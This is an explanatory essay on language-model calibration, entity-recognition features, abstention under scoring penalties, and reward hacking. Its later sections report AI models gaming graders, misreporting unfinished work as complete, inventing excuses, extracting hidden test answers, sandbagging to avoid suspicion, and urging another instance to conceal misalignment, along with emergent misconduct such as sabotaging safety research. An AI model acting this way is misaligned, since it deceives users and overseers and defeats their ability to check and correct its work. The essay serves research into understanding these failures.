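Reinforcement learning can damage the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, but a single change of temperature largely repaired this on several tests. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become about 0.81 and 0.19, and the order of the options stays the same. In these cases, training seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences without destroying the information in them.

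Nakkiran and colleagues found that, on open questions, only the base models that answered briefly were reliably calibrated, and that reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. The way reward is maximised may explain this. Suppose a model gives one answer a well-calibrated probability of 60% and another 40%, and a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model samples in those proportions, it earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always gives the likelier answer, it earns 0.6. Training for reward therefore favours repeating one answer every time, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

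A model trained this way would look certain to anyone who measured only how much its answers agree, even though it had learned nothing new about the question. Researchers would have to examine the network itself to find out whether it still represents the earlier uncertainty.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two of Google's Gemma 2 models. These programs break down a network's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

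Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another responded to the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the title "Turquoise Submarine", attributed to the Beatles. The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

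A feature that matches a model's ignorance might have no effect on its answers. The rings of a tree record its age, but the tree doesn't use them to decide anything. So the researchers intervened by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the network's internal state x:

x_new = x + αd

The researchers altered these features in the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions. In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the network greatly reduced refusals. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer. The researchers used randomly chosen features as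 a comparison.

The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The interventions also added a vector about twice the length of the internal state, so they may exaggerate the feature's normal influence. Still, the autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before it learned to decline questions, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training put an existing distinction to a new use. If so, pretraining gives a model part of what it needs to abstain, and post-training links that part to saying "I don't know".

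Anthropic's *Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads the model to decline questions by default. Features for known entities suppress this default, and the researchers suspect that hallucinations often occur when they do so by mistake. For example, a name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model can recall nothing else about the person. On this explanation, the model relies on a signal that it recognizes the name when it needs a signal that it knows the particular fact.

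A later follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the work on Gemma to other languages, including Arabic, in which the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the entity features still works in that case, so the features evidently respond to the tower's familiarity, whether or not the model's information about it is correct.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors directly. They set aside refusals and compared the network's state just before right and wrong answers. The best feature in one small Gemma model had an AUROC of 73.2, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still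 under investigation.

This signal is real but modest, and models don't report it well. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening or weakening the features shifted the replies only a little, but that shift contradicts the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model's expressions of uncertainty reflect no internal signal at all.

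### Telling models what a mistake costs

Interpretability studies mostly use small models whose internals are public, but in February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested the behaviour of four leading commercial models, again using SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which each model answered twice, independently, and judged whether its answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

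We can work out how many answers were right and wrong from the published scores, which are given with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Correct, after comparing two | Wrong, after comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
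| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. It used no database, search engine or human judge, so the information that identified the doubtful answers came from the model itself. All four models had been through post-training, which suggests that a good deal of useful disagreement remains despite the damage Nakkiran and colleagues measured. But accuracy fell for all of them, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the comparison.

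In the main experiment, the researchers used their open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. These credits for abstaining create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. All the models abstained more as the penalty rose. The table shows their average scores per question at a penalty of 1.

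| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four scores rose. Unless stating the rule also improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by prompting more careful reasoning, the extra abstentions must have mostly replaced wrong answers. If a model had abstained more often only because the instructions favoured caution, and had done so at random, it would have withheld right and wrong answers in the same proportion, and a positive score would have moved towards zero.

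Without a penalty, Claude initially abstained on about a third of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to make its best guess. If it then answered nearly everything, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer.

The models were nonetheless badly overconfident at higher penalties for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they didn't compare two answers, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct was above those levels.

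Comparing two answers improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Even with no penalty, choosing the better of two answers raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The models therefore had information about their likely errors that they didn't use when they answered only once. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the experiment is a poor basis for ranking the four companies' models. It also covers only short factual questions, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can find the weak claim in a long report.

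### How confidence responds to evidence

A model's confidence can match its accuracy without responding sensibly to reasons. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this second ability using ideas from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. If P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards, then

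- E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H),
- E disconfirms H if P(H | E) < P(H), and
- E is irrelevant to H if the two are equal.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions, trivia questions and math word problems, sometimes with a passage of evidence. Some passages were true, some conflicted with the truth, some mixed true and conflicting sentences, and some belonged to a different question. Others, called "coincidental", gave the right answer but based it on guesswork, vague memory or faulty reasoning. The table gives GPT-4o's average stated confidence and its accuracy on 200 science questions and 200 word problems.

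| Evidence | Confidence, science | Accuracy, science | Confidence, word problems | Accuracy, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| True | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| True and conflicting | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |

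GPT-4o's confidence moved in the right direction with true and conflicting evidence, but by far too little. On the word problems, true evidence raised its accuracy by 73 percentage points and its confidence by less than 7. When GPT-3.5-turbo was given conflicting evidence on the same problems, its confidence moved in the wrong direction, rising from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

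Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence on both sets of questions, though it should have made no difference. The passages also distracted the model and lowered its accuracy, so the drop in confidence was partly appropriate. Passages from a completely different field did less harm than off-topic passages from the same field as the question.

Evidence that mixed true and false sentences had almost the same effect as true evidence alone. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards correct passages of the kind found in datasets. It could also be good judgment, because a reader with enough background knowledge can ignore the false sentences, and GPT-4o's accuracy remained high.

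Kim and colleagues conclude that the results can be read as showing that language models lack justified belief in the Bayesian sense. They add that Bayesian epistemology is only one theory and that they didn't give people the same tasks. Without that comparison, the standard may be one that many human beliefs would also fail. The two models are also much older than those in the SimpleQA experiment, so newer models may respond differently.

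### Can a transformer represent uncertainty?

Ferrando and colleagues found features in language models that distinguish known from unknown names, and showed that changing them changes whether a model declines to answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more when wrong answers were penalized more heavily, and their scores improved. Neither result required an external fact-checker. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that a transformer can represent its own ignorance or use uncertainty to decide when to abstain, but these results make that hard to maintain as a claim about what happens inside the network.

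A training objective puts pressure on a model but doesn't settle what the model becomes, as Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* about the common description of language models as pattern-matchers. Yet people who deny that models can tell what they know from what they are guessing largely infer this from the pretraining objective. Work by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests how training a model to predict tokens could produce an estimate of confidence in a whole answer, because such an estimate helps to predict the tokens.

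Ackermann and Emanuilov could give a better reply. They call a model's confidence a continuous statistical variable and "not an epistemic evaluation". A smoke alarm detects smoke and triggers a useful response without weighing the evidence that the house is on fire. Similarly, a feature might detect that a name is common in the training text and trigger an answer without any part of the network assessing whether that answer is well supported. The Eiffel Tower example fits this description.

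The reply is not decisive, because some signals in a model respond to more than familiarity. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, which gives the model a reason for its answer even if the subject is obscure. Kim and colleagues' coincidental evidence is a harder test, because the passage supplies the right answer for bad reasons. On the word problems, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 99.1% with sound reasoning and 83% with faulty reasoning that ended in the correct number. GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence barely differed, at 99.8% and 98.8%.

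Kim and colleagues see no sign in their overall results that models recognise unreliable evidence, since stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence. When they measured confidence by token probabilities or repeated sampling, coincidental and true evidence had similar effects. GPT-4o's lower confidence on the word problems is therefore at most a hint that a model's confidence can depend on the quality of the reasoning.

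How much the smoke-alarm comparison counts against a model depends on the theory of justification. The woman who recognises voices on the telephone may have only a usually correct signal to go on. A reliabilist accepts this as justification, and can accept a model's signal too if the answers that pass it are mostly true. Gemini 3 Pro meets that condition on SimpleQA when it compares two answers, as about 87% of the answers it then gives are correct. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure is about 63%, which many reliabilists would consider too low. An internalist would want the model to have access to what makes an answer well supported, and neither a consistency check nor a familiarity feature provides that.

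## Whether models that reward hack know they are defeating the task's purpose

When GPT-4.1 hard-coded the string a test expected, it may have known that the program didn't do what the description asked. If so, the hack is a poor example of missing knowledge, because the model understood the task but satisfied the grader instead. If it believed the program worked, the hack looks more like a hallucination about its own work. The score is the same either way, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

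### Misunderstanding, gaming and misjudging

A model can hand in work that scores well and fails its purpose for at least three reasons:

- It misunderstands the task. For example, it may take the tests to be the real specification, so that returning whatever they expect seems to be the job.
- It games the grader. It understands what the user wants and what the grader checks, and it aims at the check.
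- It misjudges its work. It tries to do what the user wants, fails without being able to tell, and reports success.

A model that games the grader must know something about the task's purpose, while one that misjudges its work isn't justified in reporting that it has finished. A model that misunderstands the task is harder to classify, because a mistaken reading can be reasonable. OpenAI's audits found tests that checked for features missing from the task description, and a programmer used to such tests would have good reason to treat the tests as the specification.

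Changing one thing at a time should help to tell these cases apart.

| The model | Clearer instructions | News that the grader rewards something else | A question about whether the work is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task | The hacking stops | It changes course only if it takes this as news about what the user wants | It defends the work |
| Games the grader | The hacking continues unless the grader enforces the instructions | It changes course to match | It can identify the hack |
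| Misjudges its work | It still fails | It still fails | It approves good and bad work at similar rates |

Reward hacking might also be like the habit of a commuter who sets off for the office on a Saturday although she knows what day it is. A model might hard-code answers because training reinforced hard-coding, even though it would describe the task correctly if asked. Its knowledge of the task would then be the kind Broersen describes, which doesn't govern behaviour.

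Models often reward hack despite clear instructions, which suggests that they aren't simply misunderstanding the task. Zhong and colleagues told models to follow the description where the tests contradicted it. GPT-5 still passed the tests on most of the altered software tasks, which required going against the description. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the rate of reward hacking for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 20% on impossible tasks, even with clear instructions not to hack. Earlier models had similar rates.

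### Unfinished work reported as finished

Greenblatt's 2026 post is mainly about long, difficult tasks he gave to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one of them, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and make it interruptible at several points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

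On another occasion, a setup script printed errors, but the model reported that the task was done. It acknowledged the failure when he asked about it. A model merging several solutions didn't mention that one of them had scored highly because of blatant cheating, but it identified the cheating as soon as he raised the subject.

These replies show that the models could recognise the problems, but not that they had recognised them when they wrote their reports, because asking whether work is complete suggests that it might not be. Asking the same question about sound work would help show whether the question itself leads models to report problems. Greenblatt once asked an AI to look for issues where there were none, and it kept asking him where the issue was.

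The pattern of omissions is more suggestive of awareness. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially those that a program can't easily check, and they made up excuses such as nonexistent time limits. A model that had lost track of its instructions would presumably skip easy and conspicuous parts as well. But training could produce this pattern without any awareness, since graders penalize only the omissions they notice. Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omissions.

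He also set up a check that let the model stop only after it printed a sentence to the effect that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. The model sometimes printed the sentence when it was untrue. This resembles a hallucination, because the model presented a false statement as true, and also a reward hack, because the statement got the model past the check.

Some of the failures do look like misjudgment. Greenblatt had separate AI reviewers examine the work, and misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that it had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact type of cheating involved. The reviewers hadn't done the work themselves, so they had no failure of their own to cover up.

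A commenter on the Redwood Research blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it, and added that recognising a lack of ability is itself an ability. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell how much his examples reflect limited ability. He suspects learned heuristics and motivated reasoning more than deliberate sabotage, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. His evidence comes mostly from one user's experience on tasks near the limit of what the models can do, where he expects such problems to be most common.

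### Cheating that upset a measurement

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could not reliably measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks and estimates its "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR (2026) normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

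The range is so wide partly because we can't tell from a hack whether the model could have done the task honestly. If we count every hack as a failure, we treat a model that took a shortcut as if it couldn't do the work.

METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating, along with any strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Neither method makes sense as an attempt at the task, so the model must in some way have distinguished the task from its scoring. It is less clear that the model understood these methods were not allowed. In a security exercise, finding hidden files may be the goal, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

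Concealment is better evidence that a model knows it is defeating the task's purpose, since a model that thought a method was allowed would have little reason to hide it. OpenAI told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in agentic coding, where a model takes actions as well as writing text, though the absolute rates are low.

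### When training describes the hack as permitted

If a model that learns a hack detects only which programs pass, an instruction permitting the hack should make little difference to what else the model learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic compared training with and without such an instruction in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results and replicates the central finding.

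The Anthropic researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with graders that could be fooled. Models that learned to fool them also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research on AI safety. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. The researchers then told the models, in a system prompt (a standing instruction), that reward hacking was acceptable during training. With this technique, called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but did not develop the broader misconduct.

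Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, modelled on those of Zhong and colleagues. A program could pass by containing the expected answers or by exiting before any test ran. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from an AI auditor that put the model in compromising situations. The other two came from tests in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

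Models trained with a prompt that called reward hacking aligned behaviour learned to hack, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned it. Models that learned to hack without that prompt became more misaligned as they learned.

This suggests that, without the prompt, training reinforced hacking as something the developers didn't want. It doesn't show that models recognise hacks unaided, because the system prompts in both studies contained hints about the available hacks. The result could also arise with little insight into any particular task. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links reward hacking with broader misalignment, and a model could learn that link from text about cheating without working out what each program was for.

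They also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking more favourably, maintained this view in debate and approved more of its own hacks. But once it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the ordinary reward hackers.

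If the model's stated opinion had guided what it learned from hacking, the documents should have worked like the prompt. Jose and Stastny think the documents added a new opinion without removing the older association. They also tested documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. The original model made no such link, but this time the documents worked, and the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions when it learned to hack. All these results come from one model and one set of programming problems, with four or five runs for each main condition.

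The effect of inoculation prompting is uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so ordinary tests no longer detect it.

### Whether models pursue reward

A model that games graders may be pursuing reward, or it may just have habits shaped by reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it. GenProg's empty lists, for example, earned a perfect score even though GenProg didn't reason about a grader.

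If a model learns that graders now reward something else, it should change its behaviour if it was pursuing reward, but not if it was acting out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a test on this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

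Telling a model in the prompt what the grader likes would be unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did recognise it and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. Højmark and his co-authors instead trained models further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. This created another problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader G and another party D opposite preferences about a behaviour f, and trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

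Δ = logit R(G wants f, D opposes it) − logit R(G opposes f, D wants it)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm prevents differences near 0% and 100% from looking artificially small.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but in three of the four tests it rated a model trained to please users as slightly more inclined to please the grader.

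They then examined checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training) from a run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The values of Δ follow from these rates.

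| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a test that let the model falsify regulatory reports. When the choice was neutral, such as single or double quotation marks, the model tended to side with the grader more as the run went on, averaged across 14 tests, while its preferences among other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, with a model increasingly following hints about reward over direct instructions as this kind of training went on.

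Habit alone can't explain the late checkpoint's results. A model that broke promises purely from habit would have done so at similar rates whatever the documents said about the grader, but this checkpoint's rate fell from 87% to 9% when they described the grader differently. The 87% is weak evidence on its own, because the checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, which would fit either a habit or a default belief that graders reward finished tasks.

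Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, the hacking version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Kimi had learned a drastic hack, but its beliefs about graders still had fairly little effect on its choices, which is consistent with Turner's argument. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have influenced another company's model less.

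Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that high reward doesn't require a representation of reward. The disagreement is over how much reward hacking in practice depends on beliefs about graders. Greenblatt thinks much, perhaps most, of the behaviour he saw comes from a patchwork of motivations that did well in training, rather than a single coherent aim. Opus 4.5 often stopped early even after he emphatically told it not to. A wish to please him doesn't easily explain this, though a model trying to satisfy an imagined grader might have ignored him too. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs*, Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research take the stronger view that recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to hack because it raises their score.

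A reward-seeking model has to distinguish what the grader rewards from what its developers want, but it can be wrong about either. The documents in the o3 experiment were false, so the model's beliefs about the grader were not knowledge. Models also make mistakes without such documents. Forkast reports that in about 70% of one set of samples where a model was trying to game an evaluation, the model was completely wrong about what behaviour the evaluation measured, and its strategy was ineffective.

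### What models write about their own hacks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes describes a hack explicitly. In one run of the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It predicted that the grader would fail an honest refusal, called its own plan deception and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither case looks like misunderstanding or misjudgment. But Højmark and colleagues chose the o3 transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

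Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing about the grader. In tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contained such an action without written reasoning about graders.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it. Elaborate exploits should therefore leave better evidence than simple ones. Adding a line that returns the expected value takes hardly any planning, so if a model doesn't mention doing this, we can infer little about what it understood.

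A model's answers when questioned afterwards are weaker evidence, because it may be constructing an explanation only then. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 about the time limits it had invented, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop and agreed that this was bad behaviour. He gives this admission little more weight than another AI's reading of the same transcript, because he doubts that the model has enough access to its own workings. Kallay and Gehrman's complaint that a chatbot's reasons are only more text partly applies here. Jose and Stastny's experiment with documents adds to the doubt, because the model's favourable opinion of reward hacking was a poor predictor of what it would learn from hacking.

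Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings by Anthropic that rely on a model's internal activity rather than on what it writes. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from more secure ones, and the difference grew over training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation affects what the model does, as the features for unfamiliar names do in Gemma. But a network could represent how easily a grader can be fooled without representing that fooling it defeats the user's purpose.

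## What happens to the failures when training is changed

If training causes hallucination and reward hacking, changing the data or the rewards should change how often they happen. Most people who attribute these failures to a lack of justified knowledge could accept that. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that incentives may reduce guessing, but they predict that some hallucination will remain until something outside the model checks its claims. A lower error rate is therefore weak evidence against their view. A model that had learned to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, including on subjects outside its training, would be stronger evidence.

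### Teaching a model when to say "I don't know"

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on a set of questions that included some about things that barely appeared in its pretraining data. They hypothesized that the model can't easily learn the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions, but can reduce its errors by learning what kind of answer they usually receive. It would then give that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

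They tested this first with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on these two versions both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second towards an even split between B and C.

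For trivia questions, the researchers measured unfamiliarity by asking the pretrained model each question 12 times and counting its wrong answers. They then compared three sets of training data:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
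- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, it used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

"I don't know" appeared equally often in the training data of two of the models, but only one of them used it selectively, so the phrase's frequency can't explain the difference. That model must have linked the phrase to some signal that a question was unfamiliar. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the model may have learned which kinds of trivia are hard.

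Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more in the first version and abstained more in the second. Only the reward for abstaining differed, so this is direct evidence that the reward changes whether models guess, a step that Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks leaves untested.

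### Rewarding supported facts

Other changes to the reward have done much less. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, worked with two 7-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning. They were concerned that a reward for the final answer alone can reinforce a chain of invented facts that happens to end correctly. So they had one program split the reasoning into separate claims and another check each claim against Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 2 points regardless of the reasoning, and any other answer earned

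−1 + min(supported claims / 15, 1)

A wrong answer therefore earned 0 instead of −1 if Wikipedia supported at least 15 of the claims behind it. The researchers also added or deducted a point for the format. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 11.2% |
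| Fine-tuned on worked answers only | 4.1% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the factual reward | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Trained with the factual reward only | 1.3% | 11.0% |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the factual reward did not help without it. The other model's SimpleQA accuracy fell from 5.2% to 4.6% after the full method was applied. Ren and colleagues conclude that the method effectively reduces hallucination, but the gains are small. They also calculated SimpleQA accuracy only on the questions a model chose to answer.

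The reward formula may partly explain the weak results. It scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so it still favours guessing. It also counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant, so a model could raise its score by padding its reasoning with well-known facts about the people in the question. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a better reward could teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

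### Scoring stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a more successful change. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

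If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last expression is largest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which gives an average reward of p². If its answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.04, while claiming certainty gives −0.6. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

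This second property depends on the choice of penalty. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which would earn 0. The same is true whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a bounded penalty.

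The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

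| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. On the other tests, it was wrong on 46% of questions and its calibration error was 0.46. The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it on the other tests, with almost no loss of accuracy.

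This model's calibration does not by itself show that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since a model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would also be calibrated on HotpotQA. This model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% of the time on the other tests, compared with 50% for the model rewarded only for correctness. It was also less likely than that model to express high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

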